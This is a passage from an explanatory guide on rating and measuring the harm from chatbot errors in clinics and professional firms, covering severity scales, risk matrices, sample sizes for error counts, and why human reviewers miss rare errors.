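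| Level | One patient | More than one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery, minor upset or inconvenience | – |
| Significant | Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery, minor upset or inconvenience |
| Considerable | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
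| Major | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury without quick recovery | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma |
| Catastrophic | – | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury without quick recovery |

An injury moves up exactly one level when it affects more than one patient. Two deaths and two hundred deaths are both catastrophic.

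The clinic might rate four possible errors like this.

| Error in the reply | What could follow | Level |
|---|---|---|
| It says the clinic has booked a routine vaccination, which is untrue | A wasted journey | Minor |
| It confuses two results and tells a healthy patient that a scan found a tumour | A week of believing they have cancer | Significant |
| It tells a patient who can't stop vomiting to keep taking a water tablet | Dehydration and a few days in hospital | Considerable |
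| It gives a dose ten times too high | Death | Major |

Two doctors could easily disagree about the false cancer result, because the scale doesn't define the point at which significant trauma becomes severe. They should agree on a rating and add the example to the clinic's copy of the scale. The clinic can also now define the "serious harm" that three drafts a week could cause, for instance as any harm rated considerable or worse.

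Researchers have already used this scale on text from a language model. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied 450 clinical notes, nearly all written by GPT-4 from transcripts of mock consultations. Doctors checked the notes for hallucinations (content that the transcript didn't support) and omissions. They judged that 44% of the hallucinations, but only 16.7% of the omissions, could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

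The researchers conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. That is true of any single error, but omissions were far more common, with 1,712 compared to 191 hallucinations. As a result, 286 omissions could have affected care, compared to 84 hallucinations. A clinic that looked only at the average severity of each type would focus on hallucinations and overlook the larger group. The rates are a poor guide to current products because the model is now old and the researchers all worked for Tortus AI, the company whose prompts they were testing.

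### Scales for other professions

Severity levels for lawyers, accountants and engineers need to cover more than injury, because a chatbot's error may make a client lose money or a legal right. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, suggests first choosing the criteria, then using them to define each level, and then adding examples from the product. For professional work, sensible criteria are the money lost, the rights lost, any sanction, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

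| Level | Money | Rights and sanctions | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Too little to be worth claiming | None | Yes, with a corrected letter |
| Significant | The client notices the loss but can absorb it | A complaint, or a missed deadline that the other side will extend | Yes, with some work |
| Considerable | The client has to change their plans | A fine or reprimand, or the loss of an easy way to enforce a right | Partly |
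| Major | The client loses a home, a pension or a business | A valuable right is gone for good, or a professional can no longer practise | No |
| Catastrophic | Several clients suffer a major loss | Several clients lose such a right | No |

A firm can put figures in the money column, but it should check that the ranges don't overlap. *Grading Scale According to Actual Harm*, from the NHS trust DCHS, rates a financial loss of £5,000 to £50,000 as moderate, but the level below covers £500 to £50,000, so a loss of £20,000 fits both.

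Suppose a solicitor asks a chatbot to summarise an injury claim, and the summary gives the deadline for starting proceedings as 14 June instead of 14 May. If the solicitor relies on that date, the client could lose a claim worth £200,000 with little hope of reviving it, so the severity would be major. Courts have also sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, and the severity of such a sanction would usually be considerable.

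In the finance example, a customer types "I dispute this transaction", and the bank's chatbot replies politely and accurately but never passes the message to the disputes team. According to the article on Mondaq, a formal notice of a billing error under US credit rules must generally be in writing and reach the lender's designated address within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. A customer who thinks the bank is handling the dispute may miss that deadline and lose access to the formal procedure. That loss is considerable if the sum is large.

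In engineering, a chatbot might copy a balcony's design load from an old drawing but write pounds instead of kilograms, which makes the load less than half its true value. If the engineer uses that figure, the balcony could collapse with several people on it, which is catastrophic on the NHS scale. If the builder queries the figure, the firm loses a week. RDaSH's *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), from another NHS trust, tells staff to choose the most appropriate type of consequence and rate the risk under that heading. It is safer to rate the risk under every heading that applies and keep the highest rating, because an engineer thinking about the budget might choose the financial heading.

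### The worst outcome or the likely one

Most people who take naproxen with warfarin for a few days suffer no lasting harm. Some have a stomach bleed and need hospital treatment, and a few die. A team rating a chatbot reply that recommends the combination has to decide which of these outcomes to base the severity rating on.

According to MIRI's former risk assessor, engineers look for the worst credible scenario. In an oil refinery, an exploding reactor is credible and a meteor strike is not. The scenario must be credible because someone with enough imagination can connect almost any error to a death. The clinic could ask whoever proposes an outcome to describe each step from the error to the harm. It could then reject outcomes that need a remarkable coincidence at any step and keep those that clearly don't, such as a fatal bleed.

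Rating only the most likely outcome would hide the deaths. A team that rates only the worst outcome might pair it with the wrong likelihood, such as the frequency of all bleeding instead of fatal bleeding, and greatly overstate the risk. The team can avoid both mistakes by giving the hazard three lines in the log, one for each outcome and its likelihood. This takes more work, so it makes sense only for hazards whose outcomes differ this much.

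Some harm appears late. If a patient reads in a reply that blood in the urine is probably nothing, they may feel well for six months while a cancer grows. The team should rate the eventual harm, even though a survey a week later would find only satisfied patients. An error can also go unnoticed until someone needs the information. MIRI's assessor calls this a hidden failure and compares it to a flat spare tyre. If the software files each reply in the patient's record, a draft with the incorrect entry "no allergies" may do nothing until a hospital doctor reads it two years later and prescribes penicillin.

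Repeated errors are harder to rate. A pharmacist who misremembers the daily limit for paracetamol misleads the people who ask that day, but if a model update changes the limit the chatbot gives, every reply that mentions paracetamol could be wrong. If there are 40 such replies a week and nobody notices for five weeks, the flaw reaches 200 patients, and the clinic should use the column for more than one patient.

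If the three dangerous drafts a week have unrelated causes, each puts one patient at risk, and their number belongs in the likelihood rather than the severity. The clinic can therefore log a single wrong dose and a flaw that repeats it as separate hazards. The likelihood of the repeating flaw is how often such a flaw arises, not how many replies it affects, because the severity already includes the number of patients. In industries where one event could kill many people, assessors use an extended scale and expect several independent layers of protection.

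### Why human review doesn't lower the severity

A doctor's review reduces the chance that a patient takes the tenfold dose, so its effect belongs in the likelihood rating. If the doctor misses the error, the overdose is as dangerous as it would have been without the review. A manager who also rated the severity as minor because a doctor will catch the error would count the same safeguard twice. This would also move the overdose down the list before anyone had asked how reliably doctors catch such errors.

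According to an FMEA training sheet on Elsmar, a website for quality engineers, teams should change a severity score only if they have eliminated the failure mode. This is a little too strict, because some controls limit the harm itself. If a pharmacy hands out only a few tablets at a time, a patient with the wrong instructions may run out before taking a fatal amount. The clinic could then reasonably lower the severity score for that drug. Review would never justify a lower score, because it doesn't limit the harm from an error that gets through.

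This mistake is easy to make with NHS England's hazard log template, which has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by Safehand, a consultancy that trains people in the NHS safety standards, reports that organisations fill in these columns very differently. The standard doesn't define existing controls, and the guidance describes them as measures that are already in place and will remain. Safehand counts ordinary clinical practice and professional training as existing controls, and everything else as additional.

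A clinic should list its doctors' review of chatbot-drafted letters as an additional control and rate the initial risk without it. Doctors have always read letters before signing them, but checking text from a chatbot is a new task, and the clinic has no record of how well its doctors do it. If the clinic listed the review as an existing control, the initial risk would already assume that the review works.

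### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. The team finds the row and column for a hazard and reads the risk rating where they meet. In the NHS documents' matrix, 5 is the highest risk.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
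| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the clinic decides that the naproxen reply carries a medium likelihood of minor harm, a low likelihood of considerable harm and a very low likelihood of death. All three pairs have a combined rating of 2. The NHS's *Core Information Standard* used the highest combined rating for each hazard and, where different pairs tied, generally recorded the lower severity. Under that rule, the clinic's log would list a drug combination that can kill as minor. The standard acknowledged that missing information might very occasionally lead to a death, but described this as very unlikely, partly because the shared record was an addition to existing systems. A patient at home, by contrast, may have only the clinic's reply to rely on.

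The words for likelihood are ambiguous too. Asgari and colleagues called an error's likelihood very low if the error appeared in fewer than 1% of notes. Three dangerous drafts in 1,000 is 0.3%, so if those errors could kill, the matrix score is 2. But the likelihood of at least one such draft in a year is very high, which makes the score 5. The clinic therefore has to set the period before anyone chooses a row.

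Tony Cox, an American risk analyst, made the best-known case against these grids in "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008). As Talbot (2018) summarises it, Cox found that a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, or even rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

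Even a matrix with only two rows and two columns can rank hazards worse than chance. Suppose a financial adviser calls a likelihood high if it is above 50% a year, and a loss high if it is above £50,000. A hazard is rated low if neither figure is high and medium if one is. A hazard with a 40% chance of costing £35,000 has an expected loss of £14,000 and is rated low. A hazard with a 65% chance of costing £10,000 has an expected loss of £6,500 but is rated medium. In both cases, the likelihood and the loss as a percentage of £100,000 add up to 75. If that were true of every hazard on the adviser's list, each medium hazard would have a smaller expected loss than each low one. The matrix would then put every pair of one low and one medium hazard in the wrong order, while tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

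Real lists aren't so neat, but Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's result, points out that many situations do mix likely small losses with unlikely large ones. The clinic's errors fit that pattern, since only 3 of the 30 a week are the dangerous kind. People add further distortions when they choose the ratings. JPT's *Risk management*, an article for petroleum engineers on 30 papers that recommend and use matrices, lists centring bias, the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, as a known defect.

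Matrices remain popular partly because they are simple and colourful. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people also turn to them when they have little or no data. Talbot concedes that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading ratings, but defends the matrix as a way for a well-run workshop to produce and present timely results. This seems right, because if a doctor and a receptionist put the same hazard in different cells, they have found something worth discussing, even if neither cell is correct.

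Talbot also objects that Cox's paper used a poor example of a consequence table and had no proper descriptions of likelihood. Better descriptions would help people agree on which cell a risk belongs in, but they wouldn't fix the adviser's matrix, which ranks risks in the wrong order even though every category has an exact boundary.

### The priority number

Teams using FMEA have traditionally multiplied three scores to get a risk priority number:

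severity × occurrence × detectability.

Each score usually runs from 1 to 10, and higher is worse, so a 10 for detectability means that nobody is likely to notice the error in time. Suppose the clinic gives the fatal overdose a 10 for severity but only 2 for occurrence and 2 for detectability, because it thinks the error is rare and doctors usually spot it. A reply that uses a patient's former surname gets 2, 5 and 5. The priority numbers are

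10 × 2 × 2 = 40 for the overdose, and 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 for the surname.

A team working down the list would correct the surnames first.

The fault lies in multiplying ordinal scores, which rank the levels without measuring the distance between them. As *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* explains, a 4 is worse than a 2 but not twice as bad, so multiplying such numbers has no clear meaning. If the clinic labelled a fatal outcome 20 instead of 10, the overdose would score 80 and go to the top, although the levels would be in the same order and nothing about the patients would have changed.

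Detectability is also a problem when the main safeguard is a person. If the clinic had less trust in its doctors to catch errors and gave the overdose an 8 for detectability, the overdose's priority number would be 160. Whether a fatal error ranks above or below a wrong surname can therefore depend on an untested opinion about how well doctors review the output.

The American and German car industries dropped the priority number in their joint 2019 handbook. Quality Digest (2020) explains that the handbook replaces it with a table of action priorities, which gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Human inspection can never score better than 6 for detection. That limit would correct the clinic's ranking even in the old formula, because with a detection score of 6 for both errors, the overdose scores 120 and the surname error 60.

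The new table gives very little credit for detection, which can produce odd results. Quality Digest applies it to a factory that fitted electrical contacts to stop a drill whenever a part was out of position. The positioning errors disappeared, but the priority stayed high. This bias is useful for a clinic that relies on review, because it favours preventing a wrong dose over hoping that someone spots it. Many people still multiply the ratings instead, as *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* does.

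The car industry's older manuals had a simpler fix, which was to require attention for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its priority number. The clinic can do the same by separately listing every hazard that could credibly kill or permanently disable someone and discussing each one individually. A matrix is good enough for ranking the rest. Staff can get through a separate list of eight hazards in an afternoon, but if forty of the fifty are on it, they have probably included some that aren't credible.

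## Estimating how often harmful errors occur

The rate of 3 dangerous drafts in every 1,000 is invented, and a real clinic wouldn't know its own rate when it bought its chatbot. It would have only a supplier's brochure and perhaps some published test scores, but it would still have to estimate the likelihood of each hazard in its log.

### What a test score measures

Leading models got very different results in autumn 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. The results page for the test's current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

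It would be easy to read 59% as the share of answers that are wrong, but the firm defines the rate differently:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The hallucination rate excludes questions that a model answers correctly. It measures the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of saying that it doesn't know. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%. It gives wrong answers to 59 of the remaining 100. Another model answers only 300 correctly but has a rate of 11%, so it gives wrong answers to 77 of the remaining 700. The second model is much better at admitting when it doesn't know, but it gives more wrong answers across the same 1,000 questions.

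Even the number of wrong answers would be a poor estimate for the clinic. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that only an expert could answer, each with a short, exact answer such as a name or a number. The model gets no documents or search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. The clinic's chatbot has part of the patient's record, deals mostly with ordinary questions and writes whole letters. It could copy a dose correctly from the record but leave out the warning that should go with it, an error that a test of short answers wouldn't detect. The test also treats all wrong answers alike, so a mistake about the heating value of coke counts as much as one about a drug. Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their grouping of models by reliability holds in other settings.

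The scores can still help the clinic choose which models to try. If patients often ask things that the record doesn't answer, a model that rarely guesses is a better candidate. The clinic has to read a model's drafts to find out how many could hurt someone.

### Counting errors in 450 notes

Asgari and colleagues, whose severity ratings helped compare hallucinations with omissions, also show what counting errors directly involves. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations in each, mostly to compare different prompts, the written instructions sent to the model with each request. Fifty doctors helped check the notes. For each of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, two of the doctors checked the transcript to find hallucinations. They also checked the 49,590 transcript sentences against the notes to find omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

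The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the note sentences, and the notes omitted 3.45% of the transcript sentences. Errors that could have affected the patient's care counted as major.

These percentages look small partly because they are calculated per sentence. The average note had 29 sentences, and there were 19 major hallucinations and 64 major omissions per 100 notes (84 and 286 in total). Doctors sign whole notes, so the rate per note is more useful to them. The two percentages also can't be compared directly, because hallucinations are counted as a share of the sentences in the note, while omissions are counted as a share of those in the much longer transcript.

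The overall rates also don't describe any product, because they average good prompts with bad ones and include an experiment in which doctors wrote the notes. The comparisons between prompts are more informative. Each row in this table covers 25 notes.

| How the model wrote the notes | Major hallucinations | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| First structured prompt | 4 | 24 |
| Revised prompt | 1 | 10 |
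| Extracting a list of facts first, then writing the note | 25 | 47 |

The revised prompt replaced the first prompt's statement that every decision was "life or death" with more concrete instructions, such as always recording whether the patient has drug allergies, noting important negatives like the absence of a fever, and writing "unknown" where the transcript gave no answer. Extracting the facts first produced by far the most errors of the three methods, although it sounds the most careful, and the researchers rejected it. In a separate series of experiments on notes in a fixed format for record systems, changes to the prompt cut major omissions from 61 to none.

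With only 25 notes per prompt, some of these differences could be luck. If the first two prompts were equally prone to major hallucinations, five errors would still split at least as unevenly as four to one about 38% of the time. The rise from 4 to 25 is far too large to be luck.

GPT-4's error rates are now out of date, but the method works for any model. Senior clinicians at Tortus AI made the final decision on each label, even though the company was testing its own prompts. A clinic that copies the method should give that decision to someone who didn't choose the chatbot.

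### Deciding what counts as an error

Doctors can check a consultation note against a transcript, but they have no single correct text for checking a reply to a patient, because two good doctors may answer the same message differently. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) measured how much such replies differ in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* At Dartmouth, they collected 146,000 conversations from a rural US health system, each with a patient's message and a clinician's reply. They used nearly all of these to train models and tested the models' drafts on three smaller sets totalling 700 cases. Software compared each draft with a clinician's reply and estimated how much the clinician would have to add and delete.

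The best models would have reduced the editing by 25% to 26%. The remaining three quarters can't be treated as the chatbot's mistakes, because when the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it reduced the editing by only 24%. Dartmouth's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, attributes the editing to errors and extra details, but the study measured edits and gives no rate of errors or harm.

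Some of the differences clearly matter. The announcement describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and constantly felt sick. The AI's draft suggested that adjusting to the medication might involve a change of diet, and the physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small open models with no special guidance did so in 2% of theirs. Larger models may well ask more often, but a clinic should check whether its own chatbot does.

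The clinic therefore needs to write down which errors matter before anyone starts counting. It might include any error that could lead a patient who followed the reply to take the wrong medicine or dose, delay care they need, or go without information they need to stay safe. Serious errors would still be those that could cause harm rated considerable or worse.

The definition should also settle the cases that doctors are likely to dispute. Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians agreed very little on when to include a backup plan, such as whom to call if the patient feels dizzy. Some thought such plans burdened patients more than they helped. The clinic could require a backup plan in any reply about blood thinners and leave it optional in replies about hay fever. If staff decide this after reading the drafts, they may be tempted to choose a definition that excludes the errors they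 have found.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The clinic should sample at random from the messages that patients actually send, including confused ones and those that arrive late at night. It should save each draft before the doctor edits it, and keep the drafts that doctors discard. If it sampled only the letters that went out, it would be measuring how often the chatbot and the doctor together make errors, rather than the chatbot alone.

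A simple random sample would contain few of the riskier messages. Earlier, the clinic's 30 weekly errors consisted of 6 among 900 routine replies and 24 among 100 replies about medication. It could label 300 drafts of each kind, and it would then expect to find about 2 errors in the routine group and 72 in the medication group. Dividing 74 by 600 would give an error rate of 12%, which is far too high because half the sample is about medication but only a tenth of the real messages are. Weighting each group by its share of the messages corrects this:

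0.9 × 2/300 + 0.1 × 72/300 = 0.6% + 2.4% = 3%.

Two people should label every draft without seeing each other's labels or the doctor's edits. They need the patient's full record, since the chatbot may have received only part of it. A third person can settle disagreements. The clinic should then report the number of drafts and the number of errors at each level of severity. "Three serious errors and 27 lesser ones in 1,000 drafts" is much more useful to a manager than "97% accurate", because the percentage would be the same if all 30 errors were lethal.

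This count gives the likelihood of a dangerous draft, which is higher than the likelihood that a patient comes to harm.

### How many drafts are enough

Suppose the clinic labels 100 drafts and finds no serious errors. This is hardly reassuring, because at the clinic's true serious error rate of 0.3%, it would happen about 74% of the time.

If a serious error occurs in a share *p* of drafts, the probability that *n* drafts contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this probability 5%:

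(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives an upper 95% bound of *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a sample of size *n* would contain at least one serious error more than 95% of the time.

| Drafts with no serious error | Upper bound on the rate | Chance of such a clean sample if the true rate is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
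| 51 | 6% | 86% |
| 300 | 1% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

To show that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts, the clinic needs to check about 3,000 drafts and find no serious errors. If it finds one, it needs about 4,700 drafts in total, with no other serious errors, to support the same claim.

Published studies of patient messages are often much smaller. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) evaluated replies to 51 selected messages, enough to show that clinicians preferred the drafts from two hospital-managed systems to those from the record software's supplier. But if all 51 replies from one system had been free of serious errors, its true rate of serious errors could still have been as high as 6%, even assuming the messages were a random sample. The clinicians had occasional concerns about clinical recommendations,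 and the study concludes that human review is still necessary.

Estimating an error rate takes more drafts than ruling out a high one. If the rate were 0.3%, the clinic would have to label about 3,300 drafts to expect ten serious errors. Even if it found ten, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.15% to 0.55%. If two people each spent five minutes labelling every draft, the work would take 550 hours in total.

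The clinic can save time by concentrating on the risky messages. If all the serious errors were in replies about medication, their rate there would be 3%, and the clinic could expect to find ten by checking about 330 of those drafts. But it would learn little about the other messages. Even if it checked 300 routine drafts and found no serious errors, the upper bound on their error rate would be 1%. That would allow up to nine serious errors a week among 900 replies, three times as many as the clinic already knows about.

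The rule also assumes that the drafts are independent. Running the same 30 messages 100 times produces 3,000 drafts and shows how much the replies vary, but it covers only 30 patients' problems. Asgari and colleagues reused consultations to compare prompts fairly, so their 450 notes don't represent 450 different patients either.

### Why omissions are undercounted

Labellers will miss some errors, so a draft they mark "clean" may still contain one. If they catch only two thirds of the serious errors, the upper bound after a clean sample is 4.5/*n* instead of 3/*n*. The clinic can estimate the share they catch by planting known errors in the sample.

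Labellers are especially likely to miss omissions, which they can notice only if they know what should be there. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study in which AI-drafted clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. "The patient has a cough" seems complete without "for six weeks", but the duration could be the reason to order a chest X-ray.

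Comparing the two labellers' marks can show how much they are missing. Ecologists use the same idea to count the fish in a lake: they mark the fish in one catch and see how many of them turn up in the next. If the labellers work independently, the total number of errors is roughly

errors found by the first × errors found by the second ÷ errors found by both.

Suppose that in 1,000 drafts the first labeller finds 12 false statements and the second finds 10, all of which the first also found. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 10 = 12, so they have probably found them all. For omissions, the first finds 9 and the second finds 8, but only 4 of these were found by both. The estimated total is 9 × 8 ÷ 4 = 18, but together they found only 13. The clinic would have counted 25 errors when the likely number is 30, and all five missing errors would be omissions.

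With numbers this small, the estimate is rough, and it is probably too low because both doctors are likely to miss the same hard-to-notice omissions. A better remedy is to have the labellers first read the patient's message and record, list what a safe reply must contain, and then look for each item in the draft. This takes longer than reading the draft alone, but the list gives them something to check the draft against, as the transcript did for Asgari and colleagues' doctors.

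### Starting again after a change

An error rate is specific to the model and prompt used to measure it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate on its test had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. A clinic that had measured its error rate with the older model would have had little idea of its rate with the newer one.

An update can also make a chatbot worse at some tasks while raising its overall score, so a clinic that relies on the overall score can miss the decline. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software code because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

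The tests change too. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and the 51% for GPT-6 Astra come from different sets of questions. The higher figure does not necessarily mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is worse. The clinic can avoid this problem by keeping its own definition of an error and its own test messages the same from one version to the next.

After a change of model or prompt, the clinic has to restart its count towards 3,000 clean drafts. A full count takes at least three weeks of messages, and the provider may change the model at any time. A smaller check can still detect a large increase in errors. The clinic could keep 100 messages whose earlier drafts it has already labelled, run them through the new version and label the results. The jump from 4 major hallucinations to 25 was obvious in only 25 notes. A check of that size can't show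 that a serious error rate of 0.3% has stayed the same, so the clinic should treat the rate as unknown until it has labelled more drafts.

### Comparing the chatbot with people

Doctors make mistakes in the letters they write themselves, so three serious errors in 1,000 drafts might be better or worse than what patients received before. Asgari and colleagues argue that their best prompts produced fewer errors than people do. In an earlier study they cite, notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions. The revised prompt produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, or 0.04 and 0.4 per note.

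This comparison is biased in the model's favor because the earlier study didn't assess how the errors would affect patients, and so didn't count only major ones. The revised prompt also produced 74 minor omissions. Including them raises the average from 0.4 to 3.4 per note, only a little below the four in notes written by people.

Asgari and colleagues also compared the model with clinicians more directly, by having clinicians write notes from the transcripts and checking them for errors by the same method. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. This comparison is better evidence because the task and the definitions were the same, although doctors don't normally write notes from a transcript of someone else's consultation. It suggests that people and models make different mistakes, so a clinic that counted only hallucinations would judge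 the chatbot too favourably.

The clinic could mix chatbot drafts with replies that its doctors wrote before it had the chatbot, and give them all to the same labellers. The labellers might recognise some chatbot drafts by their length or tone, but they would at least apply the same definition of an error to both.

A comparison of error rates has to account for review, because a doctor reviews the chatbot's drafts but usually nobody reviews the replies doctors write themselves. Suppose the doctors' own replies contain 2 serious errors per 1,000 and the chatbot's drafts contain 3. The chatbot is then safer only if the reviewing doctor misses less than two thirds of the errors in its drafts. For example, 1.5 errors per 1,000 reach patients if the doctor misses half of them, and 2.25 if the doctor misses three quarters.

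No single clinic could reliably distinguish 2 serious errors per 1,000 replies from 3. To have an 80% chance of doing so, it would need to label about 39,000 replies of each kind, and the chatbot's replies alone would account for most of a year's messages. Comparing the rates of all errors that matter is more practical. Distinguishing 20 per 1,000 from 30 takes about 3,800 replies of each kind, which a group of clinics could label together if they used the same chatbot and prompt.

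## Why people reviewing AI output stop noticing errors

The number of dangerous drafts that reach patients depends partly on the miss rate, the share of real errors that a check lets through. Suppose five doctors share the clinic's 1,000 drafts, and each reviews 40 a day. Each doctor then sees an average of 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 errors that matter per day, but only 40 × 0.003 = 0.12 serious ones, or about one every eight working days. On average, a doctor reads more than 300 drafts between serious errors.

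Careful people miss rare errors for several reasons. Some take effect within half an hour and others over months, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. If the doctor misses that one draft, a manager who blames carelessness and tells everyone to concentrate may not be addressing the cause.

### Watching for too long

During the Second World War, radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched for blips that revealed German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but according to *Workload Transition* they missed more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his clock test, published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. They also got worse with time. Psychologists call this decline in detecting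 rare signals the vigilance decrement.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, describes the decline in detection as robust after the first half hour. It reproduces results from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

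A doctor who reviews 40 drafts in one evening, at a minute each, will read the last ten after the half-hour mark and should miss a larger share of the errors in them. Reviewing eight at a time between appointments should hardly affect a doctor's accuracy. The prediction is less certain for text than for radar, because a blip disappears, whereas a draft stays on the screen until someone approves it. Doctors whose attention wanders can reread the passage if they notice the lapse.

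Theorists disagree about the cause. Some think sustained attention depletes a limited mental resource. Others think people disengage from a dull task, either because their minds wander or because they rest on purpose. If the cause is depletion, the doctor needs a rest, but if it is disengagement, a change of activity might work just as well. Mackworth's telephone call supports disengagement, since answering the phone is not much of a rest. So does a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. According to the review, no single theory is likely to explain all the results. Both theories predict that splitting up the pile of drafts will help, so a clinic can do this before the question is settled.

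### Ability and threshold

Part of the decline may come from people needing to be surer before they report a signal. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to these tasks in the early 1960s, treats this threshold as separate from the ability to tell a signal from background noise.

Suppose each draft gives the doctor some impression that something is wrong, and the strength of that impression follows a bell curve across drafts without a serious error. For drafts with a serious error, the curve has the same shape but is centered two standard deviations higher. That distance measures the doctor's sensitivity to errors. The doctor stops to check any draft whose impression exceeds a certain threshold. The table shows the results for 1,000 drafts, three of which contain a serious error.

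| Threshold | Serious errors caught | Other drafts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two averages | 84%, or 2.5 of 3 | 16%, or about 158 |
| One standard deviation higher | 50%, or 1.5 of 3 | 2%, or about 23 |

Raising the threshold increases the miss rate from 16% to 50%, even though the doctors are just as good at telling drafts with errors from drafts without them. It also avoids about 135 needless checks a week. If each check takes five minutes, the doctors save about 11 hours a week in total, so the higher threshold looks efficient to them.

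Researchers still dispute how much of the vigilance decrement comes from a stricter threshold for reporting something and how much from lost sensitivity, meaning a reduced ability to tell targets from everything else. A 1977 summary found that people consistently became stricter, and that this often explained the whole decline. But a later analysis of 42 studies found a loss of sensitivity under most conditions. In 2016, Thomson and colleagues replied that a stricter threshold can look like lost sensitivity when a task produces hardly any false alarms. They asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and, for one group, added other creatures as lures. When they compared only responses to the four-legged animals and the lures, the shift in threshold remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Other researchers have since found evidence of both a stricter threshold and lost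 sensitivity, along with moments when people failed to respond.

The distinction affects what training can do. A doctor who has lost sensitivity may need a rest or clearer drafts. A doctor whose threshold has risen already knows what a dangerous draft looks like, so another lecture on the subject would probably achieve little.

### When errors are rare

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It depends on how often targets have turned up, not on how long someone has been looking, so it can affect the first draft a reviewer checks in the morning.

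Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) drew attention to the problem in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, which studied searches like those for knives in luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

Experts are affected too. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers when cancer was as rare as in normal screening, but only 12% of the same cancers when it was common. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, puts the normal rate at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened, close to the clinic's three serious errors per 1,000 drafts. If the doctors missed 12% of the 156 serious errors a year,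 about 19 would reach patients. At 30%, about 47 would. Drafts are not mammograms, so these figures only illustrate how much the effect could matter.

When targets are rare, people seem to need stronger evidence before they report one, and to give up the search sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects when targets are rare and are quicker to answer that nothing is there. A doctor might likewise read the first paragraph of a chatbot's answer closely, find it sensible and skim the rest.

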